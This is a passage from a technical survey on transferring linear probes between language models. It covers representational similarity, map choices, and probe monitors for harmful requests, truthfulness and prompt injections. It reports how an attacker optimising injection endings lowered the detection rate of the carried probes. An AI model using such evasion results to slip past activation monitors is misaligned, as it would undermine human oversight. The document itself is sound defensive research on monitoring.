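| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the model. But a small change in preprocessing could reverse the result. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, leaving extreme activation values unclipped changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Because of this, and because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, it is still unclear whether models become more alike as they grow.

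Someone who wants to carry a probe can mostly ignore this dispute, because they need to know how alike two particular language models are. The dispute is about whether larger models are more alike than smaller ones, and it involves comparing language models with vision models.

### Why the middle layers should match

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why models trained on different text should have similar middle layers. They assume that text has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom. They model this with artificial languages, whose rules expand one symbol into several, then each of those into several more, until they reach the words. Two of these languages share the upper rules and differ in the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper symbols but no words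 in common.

The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work up from the words seen so far to the likely upper symbols, then back down to the next word. If the layers carry out these steps in order, the early and late layers handle the rules specific to one language, and the middle layers hold the content the languages share. Small transformers trained on these languages had this pattern. It also appeared in a comparison of two transformers, each trained on only one of the languages.

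Doshi and colleagues distinguish similarity, where two sets of representations place the same inputs near each other, from alignment, where they use the same coordinates. A probe works on a second model without a map between the two models only if they are aligned. In their experiments, a single model aligned its two languages only when enough of its training sentences mixed them. Nothing comparable aligns separate models, and McCann's copies of Pythia were not aligned.

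The theory supports the common practice of carrying probes between models at layers near the middle. However, it predicts only that the models' representations have similar neighbourhoods, which doesn't guarantee that a linear map can accurately convert one model's representations into the other's.

### Comparing directions by their effect on outputs

The best evidence that a rotation is nearly enough comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Instead of comparing activations on the same texts, they compared directions by what they do to a model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Murphy and Brostow computed it from a middle or late layer to the final one and averaged it over many texts, which gives a matrix *J*. The final layer scores each word *t* by a dot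 product with a vector *u*ₜ, so

*v*ₜ = *J*ᵀ*u*ₜ

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Like a probe, *v*ₜ is a set of weights, and it converts between models by the same rule.

Researchers compared how 1,456 words are arranged inside 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They used a version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal and so averages zero for unrelated models. In the later layers, pairs from different families scored 0.78, against 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The final vectors *u*ₜ alone scored 0.64, so the layers in between add to the similarity.

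Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions of 300 other words into a second model. Steering with the direction for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, with much less effect on "carburetor". They measured these side effects on about 2,500 words and compared them with the side effects of the second model's own direction for the same word. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for a ridge map. At mid depth, it was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the ridge map. The rotation's correlation was about 92% of the ridge map's at both depths. Most of the gap came from differences in how far each model's directions spread. Correcting for these differences raised the rotation's correlation to 0.77 in late layers.

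A rotation can match two sets of directions perfectly only if the dot products within each set are the same up to scale. Normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length before a layer uses it, may be part of the reason this nearly holds. The weights that follow can undo a rotation but not a stretch, so the angles inside one model are not arbitrary. This does not explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow offer the Platonic hypothesis as a conjecture to explain that.

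These results come mainly from single common words in base models, which have had no chat training. Chat training heavily shapes refusal and deception, and neither corresponds to a single word, so a rotation may work less well for them.

### Evidence against a shared shape

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested Huh and colleagues' evidence with far more data. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs, but only 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other car is there, so both models find it. In a large one, the vision model matches the car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. The researchers concluded that images and text share only coarse categories.

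This is much less of a problem for carrying probes between language models. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the largest collections. Shi and colleagues also found that overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they added images, while overlap between Pythia models trained from different random starts barely changed. However, models from the same family are the easy case.

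Results for language models from different families vary a lot. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) ranked the distances between sentences in each of 16 models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The rankings correlated at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but at only 0.10 over close neighbours. Some of this drop is expected, since close neighbours are all at similar distances and small errors reorder them. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between six language models, even among captions of the same kind of object. The choice of models and texts probably accounts for much of the difference. If Wu and Khosla's 0.10 is typical, it matters for probes used on closely worded prompts like those in XSTest.

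In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, which suggests that models encode a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and Murphy and Brostow measured 0.76 between activations late in their models, so the drop seems to depend heavily on the texts and how the layers are grouped.

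In their comparison with untrained models, models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Width alone can't explain this, because neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435), and chance overlap for five neighbours among 800 problems is below 0.01. A likely reason is that even a random network gives similar activations to texts that share many words. A high score can therefore reflect the choice of texts rather than anything the models learned. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, however, replacing the trained layers with random ones lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.57.

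### What overall similarity implies for one direction

A probe uses a single direction, and CKA can be almost 1 even if the two models have nothing in common along it. Suppose each model has two independent directions, one with a variance of 10 and one with a variance of 1, and that only the large one is shared. With many texts,

CKA = 10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

A probe that reads the small direction would still do no better than chance in the second model, whatever map was used to transfer it. A few directions also dominate real CKA scores. In one of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons between vision and language models, three directions accounted for 80% of CKA's weight.

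Suppose instead that the models share only the small direction. CKA falls to 1/101, or about 0.01, but a ridge map fitted on enough anchors would find the shared direction and carry the probe perfectly. High overall similarity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a particular probe to transfer. Nearest-neighbour measures have the same problem, because they also depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance.

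Usama and Chang found that probes transferred poorly between highly similar models, but they describe no map between the models' coordinates, and poor transfer is unsurprising without one. Their probes, trained to predict whether a model would answer correctly, were 66% accurate on other models, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The evidence that a close overall match is unnecessary is stronger. Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes worked well even on texts that their ridge maps fitted poorly.

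## Carrying probes that read the prompt

Overall similarity between two models is a poor predictor of whether a single direction will carry over, so the only reliable test is to carry the probe and measure its AUROC in the new model. This is easiest for properties of the text itself, because the same labelled prompts can test the probe in every model. In comparisons of this kind, carried probes have usually kept more than 80% of the native probe's AUROC above chance, and sometimes almost all of it. Most of the weak results involve Gemma-2 models.

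### Harmful requests, true answers and hard problems

Alpman and Altun ran the most thorough test. They began with four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-12B), which form 12 ordered pairs. They then added Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, making 30 pairs across four model families. For each pair, they fitted a Procrustes map on 600 neutral sentences and used it to carry mean-difference probes from one model to the other.

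They used four main tasks. The first separates harmful from harmless requests in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. For the second, they trained the probe on 200 requests from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and tested it on the 450 prompts of XSTest, so the test changed the wording of the prompts as well as the model. The third separates true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, with different questions for training and testing. The fourth separates hard from easy competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. For hh-rlhf and MATH-500, they matched the two classes by length so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting long prompts.

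| Median AUROC | Native, first four models | Carried, first 12 pairs | Retention | Carried, 18 later pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.965 | 96.5% |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.805 | 86.6% |
| Hard problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.765 | 94.4% |

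The last two columns are a useful check because Alpman and Altun wrote down their criteria for success before running the 18 later pairs. The results barely changed. All 30 pairs come from the same six models, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. Still, no model did badly as a target. The median AUROC for unsafe requests ranged from 0.946 for probes carried into Qwen3-4B to 0.984 for those carried into Llama-3.1-8B.

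Retention measures the carried probe relative to the native one, so it should be read alongside the native score. Retention is 94.6% for hard problems, but the native probe is mediocre on that task and the carried probe is slightly worse. That figure also comes from only 108 test problems. Both probes are good at detecting unsafe requests, with a small practical difference that AUROC doesn't show. When 5% of safe prompts trigger an alarm, the carried probe catches 81% of unsafe prompts and the native probe catches 86%.

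The type of probe also mattered. Carried logistic probes matched mean-difference probes on hh-rlhf but reached only 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on MATH-500.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a message or document to override the model's real instructions. Alpman and Altun trained logistic probes to detect prompt injections, using a public collection called xTRam1. On other prompts from the same collection, the native probes had an AUROC of 0.999 and the carried ones 0.990. The carried probes lost more on a different collection, from the company deepset, where their AUROC fell to 0.846 and that of the native probes fell to 0.950.

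The anchor texts caused most of the drop in AUROC. When Alpman and Altun replaced the Wikipedia sentences with an equal mix of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten other languages, keeping the total at 600 anchors, the carried AUROC on the deepset prompts rose from 0.835 to 0.944 over all 30 pairs, which is 99% retention. The dialogue and the non-English text accounted for the gain. A map fitted only on encyclopaedia sentences probably has too little information about the directions along which chat messages differ. The mix made almost no difference to the four main tasks.

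Long documents were harder, and better anchors would probably not solve the problem. On 300 documents of about 4,000 tokens with planted instructions, carried probes trained on short prompts scored 0.72 to 0.76. Native probes trained the same way scored only 0.77, so carrying the probes accounts for very little of the loss.

When Alpman and Altun let an attacker try up to 20 endings for each injection, the attack hurt the carried probe more than the native one. The carried probe's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 50% of the injections, compared with 83% for a native probe. Combining carried probes from four layers raised the share caught to 64%.

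### Compared with classifiers that see only the text

An obvious alternative to carrying a probe for a property of the text is to train a classifier on the text. The classifier does not use the model's activations, so it works in front of any model without a map. Alpman and Altun compared carried probes with two such classifiers, one using word frequencies and the other using MiniLM, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector.

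| AUROC | Word frequencies | MiniLM | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections, same collection | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Injections, translated into Turkish | not given | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Injections, deepset collection | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful requests, JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe requests, XSTest | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The text classifiers did at least as well as the carried probe when the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts, and much worse when the wording changed. On 100 harmless prompts containing alarming words, the word-frequency classifier raised false alarms on 22% and MiniLM on 43%, while the carried probe raised none. Adding 100 harmless words to each injection lowered MiniLM's detection rate by 84 percentage points and the carried probe's by 3. On the long documents, however, the word-frequency classifier scored 0.84 and beat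 every probe trained on short prompts, though it had the advantage of training on long documents.

These baselines are weak, however. Alpman and Altun also ran a ready-made injection detector, which scored only 0.71 on xTRam1, but they did not test a large language model trained for moderation. Such a model would probably do much better on XSTest than MiniLM, but it would take far more compute to run. The comparison does show that a carried probe detects more than the vocabulary of a prompt.

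### What a carried probe is worth in labels

On hh-rlhf, a native probe needs about 19 labels to match a carried one, more than on XSTest and fewer than on MATH-500. These counts are rough. When Alpman and Altun recomputed them with other random draws of examples, the count for hh-rlhf rose from 19 to 28 and the count for TruthfulQA fell from 21 to 13.

Averaging probes carried from several old models can work better than carrying a single probe. Alpman and Altun carried a probe into each target from every model outside the target's family, scaled the carried directions to the same length and took their mean. This raised the median AUROC from 0.808 to 0.821 for true answers and from 0.967 to 0.976 for unsafe requests. On the three tasks with a real gap between the carried and native probes, averaging closed 38 to 46% of it. Averaging probably helps because each source model adds its own errors,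 which partly cancel in the mean. Adding a second source family helped more than adding a third.

The averaged probe was worth about 6 labeled examples on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and more than 64 on the other two tasks. The increase for hh-rlhf from 19 to more than 64 comes from an AUROC gain of only about 0.003. When a native probe is nearly perfect after a few dozen examples, further labels add almost nothing, so a tiny improvement is worth many of them.

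### Truth and sentiment with a different map

Sadeghi and Becker got similar retention with a different set-up. They used ridge maps fitted on 12,800 texts, a shallower layer, and probes that correct for scatter within each class. They tested all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on two properties, the truth of an answer in TruthfulQA and the sentiment of a Yelp review. The carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probes' AUROC above chance.

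The resemblance to Alpman and Altun's 86% for truth is partly coincidental. Sadeghi and Becker's native probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, so their carried probes must have scored roughly 0.87 to 0.94, well above Alpman and Altun's 0.82. Sadeghi and Becker used more anchors and a different type of probe, which may both have helped.

Sadeghi and Becker also point out that retention is flattering when the native probe is close to perfect. AUROC cannot go above 1, so a large difference between two good probes gets squeezed into a small range. They therefore converted the scores to another measure,

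*d′* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a probe's scores form two bell curves of equal width, *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. For example, a native AUROC of 0.97 gives a *d′* of 2.66. A carried probe with 86% retention has an AUROC of 0.904 and a *d′* of 1.85, which is only 69% of the native value. On this scale, Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65 to 79%. This is probably a fairer picture of the loss for someone who needs a low false-alarm rate.

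### Ten properties over five families

Kim and Han tested more kinds of text, using similarities to 300 anchors instead of a fitted map. Their tests covered five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B) and ten contrasts, which they call behavioural axes. For each contrast, they trained a logistic probe on the anchor similarities from four models and tested it on the fifth.

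The AUROC averaged over the ten contrasts was between 0.93 and 0.96 when the unseen model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 0.74 when it was Gemma-2. Kim and Han also trained a classifier to identify which of the ten contrasts a prompt belonged to. It was right 80 to 86% of the time on the first four models and 16% on Gemma-2. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The average for the four good models is a little inflated because several contrasts compare one dataset with another. The toxicity probe, for instance, had to distinguish toxic online comments from news articles, which it could do by recognising news. Toxicity, mathematics and factual questions all scored about 1.00. Contrasts within a single dataset scored lower, with 0.95 for harmful requests, 0.88 for positive film reviews and 0.77 for anger versus joy. Kim and Han do not report AUROC for native probes on the same contrasts,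 so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the transfer.

They also tested the probes for harmful requests on two new sets of prompts, without retraining. The probes averaged 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, again excluding Gemma-2. They attribute the lower score partly to borderline prompts that JailbreakBench counts as harmless, such as a request for a story whose hero uses heroin.

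Two other studies add less to this question. Chen and colleagues carried sparse probes, which use only a few features, between sizes of the same model family, where success is least surprising. Sudakov and colleagues used their mixture of layers to carry probes among seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. These probes predicted whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly, which is a harder task because it depends on what the model knows as well as on the question. They scored only 0.66 to 0.69. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66, so the mixture improved scores by at most 0.04.

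### Why Gemma failed in one study and not in others

Kim and Han converted each model's direction for each contrast to anchor coordinates, then compared the directions across models. The average cosine was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma-2 and those four. Gemma-2's cosine with the other models was about 0.62 for mathematics, 0.23 to 0.30 for harmful requests, and slightly negative for science and factual questions.

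Gemma models do not seem to represent these properties unusually. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma-3-12B with 86 to 91% retention, and the two Gemma-4 models in Alpman and Altun's study were typical targets. Their median AUROCs were 0.965 and 0.971 for unsafe requests, and 0.809 and 0.841 for true answers.

Gemma-2 does seem to represent harmfulness and toxicity. When Kim and Han trained probes on Gemma-2 alone and applied them to Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.92, close to the 0.94 to 0.95 from each of the other single sources. The probes could not have worked this well if Gemma-2 had no usable direction for these properties. The problem must therefore arise mainly when Gemma-2 is the target.

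The choice of layers may be part of the problem. Kim and Han used a layer five eighths of the way through Gemma-2 but layers between three and six eighths of the way through the others. When they used five eighths for every model, average accuracy on the ten-way task rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the spread between models fell from 0.27 to 0.18. If accuracy on the other four models didn't change, Gemma-2's must have risen from 0.16 to about 0.38. On the same assumption, its AUROC would have risen only from 0.74 to about 0.76, so the choice of layers doesn't explain most of the failure.

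The use of cosines is a better candidate. If a few directions account for most of the length of a model's activations, they also determine most of its cosines, whatever the prompt is about. Gemma-3-12B seems to have this problem, which is why its native mean-difference probe for truth reached only 0.60. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps and scatter-corrected probes could discount those directions, but anchor similarities cannot. In Alpman and Altun's tests, Gemma-4-12B's native mean-difference probe for truth reached 0.91, which suggests that the newer model has much less of this problem, at least at the layer they used.

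Nobody has shown that Gemma-2-9B resembles Gemma-3 in this respect. The Gemma-2 generation may be difficult for other methods too, since Sudakov and colleagues, who used a trained map and no cosines, found that every alignment involving Gemma-2-2B was worse than the rest. So the model generation and the method probably both contributed. Running Alpman and Altun's procedure on Gemma-2-9B would separate the two effects and take little work.

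### A negative result with small models

An independent researcher got much worse results with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researcher fitted linear maps on 10,000 samples of general text and carried probes that detected whether a news item was about sport, whether a film review was positive, and whether a statement was toxic. Between two sizes of Llama, the sport probe was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for a native probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the sport probe was 71% accurate, the toxicity probe was 64% accurate, and the film review probe was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

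Model size is the most obvious difference from the successful studies. Size alone does not convincingly explain the results, though small models may well represent properties less cleanly. Kim and Han plotted directions from eleven models, including Llama, Qwen and Phi models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and found the same groupings in the small models as in the larger ones, with only Gemma differing.

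The properties were not unusually hard to detect either. Telling sports news from other news is about as easy as a contrast can be, and Sadeghi and Becker successfully carried sentiment probes between model families.

The type of map accounts for little. The small-model maps were ridge regressions and compressed versions of them, and Sadeghi and Becker also used ridge regression. Alpman and Altun found that ridge maps carried probes somewhat worse than rotations did, but the median over their four main tasks fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, which is far too small a drop to reduce a good probe to guessing.

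The layers might matter more. The researcher chose the pair with the highest CKA, layer 18 of 26 in Gemma and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Both are late layers, but they are at different relative depths. Alpman and Altun's results for truth dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 after a small change of depth, so a poor layer can make a probe much less accurate. But their probes for unsafe requests still scored 0.93 at the worse depth, so a probe for an easy property can still work at a poor layer.

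Centring is another possibility, and it matters more here because the small-model study measured accuracy instead of AUROC. A wrong offset shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but may make the probe flag every text and be right only half the time on a balanced test set. An offset fitted on general web text could easily be wrong for film reviews. Alpman and Altun found that centring also affects training. When they centred the training activations on the training prompts' own average, their carried logistic probes scored 0.835 on the deepset injections. When they used the anchors' average, the probes scored 0.797, because the choice changed the weights the probes learned.

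When the small-model researcher fitted the map on the news items themselves, the sport probe's accuracy when carried between families dropped from 71% to 50%. This also suggests that something went wrong in the fitting, because a map fitted on more relevant text should do better. Alpman and Altun found that unlabelled texts from the probe's own domain raised their average AUROC by about 0.02.

The main limitation is that the result comes from a single pair of models from different families, one of which is a Gemma-2. Kim and Han's sentiment probe scored only 0.61 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the other models, so a poor sentiment result on this pair is roughly as expected. The result is a good reason to be careful with Gemma-2 and with fixed thresholds, but it is weak evidence that carrying probes between families fails in general.

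### Same property, different behaviour

A carried probe works only if both models encode the property in their activations and the map at least roughly matches one model's direction for it to the other's. Success is weaker evidence of shared structure when the property is easy to detect. Word frequencies alone separate the xTRam1 injections nearly perfectly, so almost any reasonable summary of the text would support a probe for them. XSTest provides better evidence because word frequencies score only 0.59 there.

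Even when a probe carries well on XSTest, the two models may treat the prompts differently. Both can represent a request as harmful while one refuses it and the other complies. The probe would correctly flag the request in both models, because its labels describe the request. Carrying is much less reliable when the label depends on what the model does. Alpman and Altun's logistic probes for whether a model gives in to a user's wrong opinion fell from 0.82 to 0.62 when carried.

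A probe's name can suggest that it predicts a model's behavior when it only classifies prompts. One of Kim and Han's ten contrasts is called sycophancy, and its probes scored 1.00 on all four models outside the Gemma family. But the labels came with the prompts in the dataset and did not depend on how any model replied. The perfect score shows that the probes can distinguish the kinds of prompt users write. It is no evidence that they can predict whether the new model will flatter the user.

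## Why a map that fits better can carry a probe worse

Alpman and Altun tried five alternatives to the Procrustes map. All five predicted activations on new neutral text more accurately than the Procrustes map did, but mean-difference probes carried with them had a lower AUROC. This is probably because a map's accuracy on neutral text depends mostly on the directions along which such text varies a lot, while a probe may need directions along which the text hardly varies.

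### What ridge regression does to small components

Take the easiest possible case, in which model B is an exact copy of model A and the right map changes nothing. Along an axis where the anchors have variance *s*, ridge regression chooses the factor *g* that minimises

*s*(1 − *g*)² + α*g*²

The first term is the average squared error from using *g* instead of 1, and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at

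*g* = *s* / (*s* + α)

With a penalty of 1, a component with a variance of 100 keeps 100/101, or 99%, of its size. A component with a variance of 0.1 keeps 0.1/1.1, or 9%. The map has lost most of the second component but still explains 99.9% of the total variance, so measuring its fit would not reveal the loss.

Least squares can shrink a component even without a penalty. Suppose a component in B varies as much as its counterpart in A but has a correlation of only 0.3 with it. Least squares then uses a factor of 0.3, because predictions closer to the average have smaller errors.

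Shrinkage harms a probe that combines several components when the map shrinks some much more than others, which is known as anisotropic shrinkage. It doesn't harm a probe that uses a single component, because AUROC ignores scale. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 along the first component above and by 2 along the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group along both. The mean-difference probe (1, 2) has an AUROC of 0.94. The ridge map turns it into (0.99, 0.18), which relies mostly on the less useful component, and the AUROC drops to 0.83.

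A rotation preserves lengths, so it cannot shrink one direction relative to another, no matter how little the anchors vary along it. This also means it can't correct for real differences in how the models stretch each direction, which is why it fits worse.

### Six maps compared

Alpman and Altun used six maps to carry the same probes between all 30 pairs of models. Three were linear: Procrustes, ridge regression, and a whitened rotation, which first rescales the directions so that the anchors vary equally along all of them. The other three were nonlinear: kernel ridge regression, a small neural network, and a Procrustes map with a small network added to correct its errors. The AUROCs below are for mean-difference probes on the four main tasks together.

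| Map | Cosine with the true activations, 600 anchors | Carried AUROC, 600 anchors | Variance explained, 20,000 anchors | Carried AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.878 | 41% | 0.891 |
| Whitened rotation | 0.68 | 0.851 | not reported | not reported |
| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.846 | 66% | 0.870 |
| Procrustes plus network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 58% | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 | 64% | 0.849 |
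| Kernel ridge | 0.71 | 0.827 | 66% | 0.875 |

The 41% for Procrustes includes one overall scale factor, which improves the fit but doesn't change any AUROC. With 600 anchors, ridge fell furthest behind Procrustes on whether an answer is true, scoring 0.738 against 0.806. Kernel ridge fell furthest behind on unsafe requests, scoring 0.892 against 0.966. For logistic probes the differences were smaller, and kernel ridge tied with Procrustes at 600 anchors.

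Alpman and Altun then measured the shrinkage. They sorted the directions of the anchor activations by variance and divided them into quarters. The top quarter held 97.3% of the variance. Ridge kept 88% of the size of components in that quarter and 12% in the bottom one. The native probes depended partly on components that ridge had shrunk. About 20% of the squared length of the native truth probe lay outside the top quarter, as did about 40% for the probe that tells hard mathematics problems from easy ones.

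With 20,000 anchors, the Procrustes-carried probes had an average cosine of 0.43 with the native ones, while those carried by ridge and the nonlinear maps had cosines between 0.07 and 0.14. Alpman and Altun take this as evidence that uneven shrinkage caused the worse transfer. The difference is suggestive, but cosine does not track performance well. Between 600 and 20,000 anchors, the cosine for ridge fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose.

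The advantage of rotations is also less general than the table suggests. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their probe transfers with a Procrustes map as a control. Its retention was higher than ridge's in seven of twelve cases, equal in two and lower in three, mostly by a few percentage points. The gap was larger for the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma-3-12B, where retention was 57% and 76% with Procrustes and 86% and 91% with ridge. Procrustes may have done worse there because a rotation, unlike ridge, cannot lower a probe's weight on the few directions that dominate Gemma-3's activations. But the truthfulness probes carried into Gemma-3 did equally well with either map, so this can't be the whole explanation.

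### Where the fit matters more

Alpman and Altun present their comparison as an extension of one in *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model can use another model's activations. The test runs a prompt containing "France" through one model and maps the activation at that word into a second model, where it replaces the activation at "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is". The swap succeeds if the second model answers "Paris".

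With a rotation and one scale factor, the median success rate for swaps was 41% over 20 pairs drawn from 12 models. Swapping in the second model's own activation for "France" succeeded 55% of the time. Random or shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. Ridge regression did significantly worse than the rotation in 11 pairs and better in one, but after Cheng and colleagues rescaled the ridge map, it did worse in only three pairs and better in four.

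So ridge seems to have done worse in this test mostly because it made activations too short overall. That matters when one writes an activation into a model, but not when one ranks prompts by a score. The uneven part of the shrinkage apparently did little damage, possibly because Cheng and colleagues fitted their maps on facts of the same kind as the test facts, so the anchors varied along the directions that mattered.

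A closer fit can help with some uses that need nearly everything in the activations at once. Rouhani (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, transferred a model's whole attention memory of a text to a model of another size in the same family, so that the second model would not have to process the text itself. Ridge maps preserved 73 to 98% of the second model's accuracy in four of six pairs and did much worse in the other two. A small neural network recovered up to 37 percentage points on a sentence-completion test in those two pairs.

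*Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, by Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, compares ways to find matching items across three or more models. Strict rotations did worse than canonical correlation analysis, which maximises agreement between the spaces. Zhou and colleagues had found that rotations beat unconstrained maps at looking up translated sentences. The best map evidently depends on the task, so good results on one task are weak evidence for another.

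### Logistic probes and mean-difference probes

The same problem arises when someone trains the probe. A probe that corrects for scatter, as logistic regression approximately does, divides the class difference along each component by that component's variance. Suppose the classes differ by 3 along one component with a variance of 9, and by 0.1 along another with a variance of 0.01. Both components separate the classes by one standard deviation, but the first gets a weight of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and the second a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10. The probe therefore depends heavily on a tiny component, which is risky in any model other than the original, though fine there.

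Alpman and Altun measured the risk by moving gradually from one kind of probe to the other:

*w*(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γτ*I*]⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes and τ the average variance per dimension. Near γ = 0 the probe corrects fully for scatter, and at γ = 1 it is the mean difference. These are the results over the first 12 pairs:

| AUROC | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
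|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, native | 0.853 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| True answers, carried | 0.602 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| Unsafe requests, native | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Unsafe requests, carried | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.970 |

The carried probe worked best at the mean difference on all four main tasks. For true answers, the last step from 0.9 to 1 made the native probe clearly worse and the carried probe slightly better. Someone who tunes a probe for accuracy on the old model will therefore tend to choose one that transfers less well. At a 5% false-alarm rate on XSTest, carried logistic probes caught 51% of unsafe requests and carried mean-difference probes caught 81%.

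Two measurements support the variance explanation. In every model pair and on every task, high-variance directions in one model matched the other model better than low-variance directions did. The low-variance part of a probe was also unstable within a single model. When Alpman and Altun trained two probes on separate halves of the same data, the cosine between the probes was 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the mean difference.

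They also tested and dropped two other ideas about logistic probes. The first was that these probes fail because much of their weight lies outside the main directions spanned by the anchors. The share of weight inside those directions had almost no correlation with retention (0.01), and removing the weight outside them helped with true answers but hurt with unsafe requests and mathematics problems.

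The second explanation was that logistic probes had too little training data. If so, their disadvantage should shrink as the training set grows, but it didn't shrink on any of the four tasks. For true answers, with γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the training set from 30 examples to 300 raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the carried AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples apparently made the probe fit peculiarities of the old model more closely.

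Low-variance directions don't explain every case. On XSTest, more training data made even native logistic probes worse, from 0.98 to 0.96. The penalty tuned on the JailbreakBench training prompts was too weak for XSTest, so that part of the loss comes from changing the prompts, not the model.

### When logistic probes do better

The main exception is the deepset collection of prompt injections, which are worded differently from the training prompts. Alpman and Altun's logistic probes scored higher on them after being carried over, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.781 for the mean difference. But the native logistic probe was also better there, by 0.944 to 0.889. With a more varied set of anchors, both carried probes came within 0.002 of their native versions, so the mean difference scored lower in that case because it was a poorer detector of injections, not because it transferred badly.

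Sadeghi and Becker's results are harder to reconcile with a general preference for the mean difference. Their best native probes for truthfulness and sentiment lay near γ = 0.5 and had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, which itself scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Yet those native probes had a retention of 81 to 91% when carried. Alpman and Altun also used TruthfulQA, but their probe for true answers at γ = 0.5 had a retention of about 56%.

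The type of map can't explain this, because Sadeghi and Becker's Procrustes control did as well as their ridge map on truthfulness. They used about twenty times as many anchors, which probably explains part of the difference, since Alpman and Altun's carried logistic probes improved from 0.820 to 0.863 when the number of anchors rose from 600 to 20,000. The two studies also differ in models, layers, prompt format and the amount of labelled data, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

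The mean difference is the safer choice when anchors are few, but only if it works in the old model. Gemma-3's mean differences were already poor probes in Gemma-3 itself, and they scored only 0.52 to 0.58 after Sadeghi and Becker carried them to other models. Probes from a model like that need some correction for scatter.

### Nearly perpendicular and nearly as good

In Alpman and Altun's tests, carried probes for hard mathematics problems were almost perpendicular to the native probes, with a cosine of about 0.13, but still kept about 95% of the native probes' AUROC above chance.

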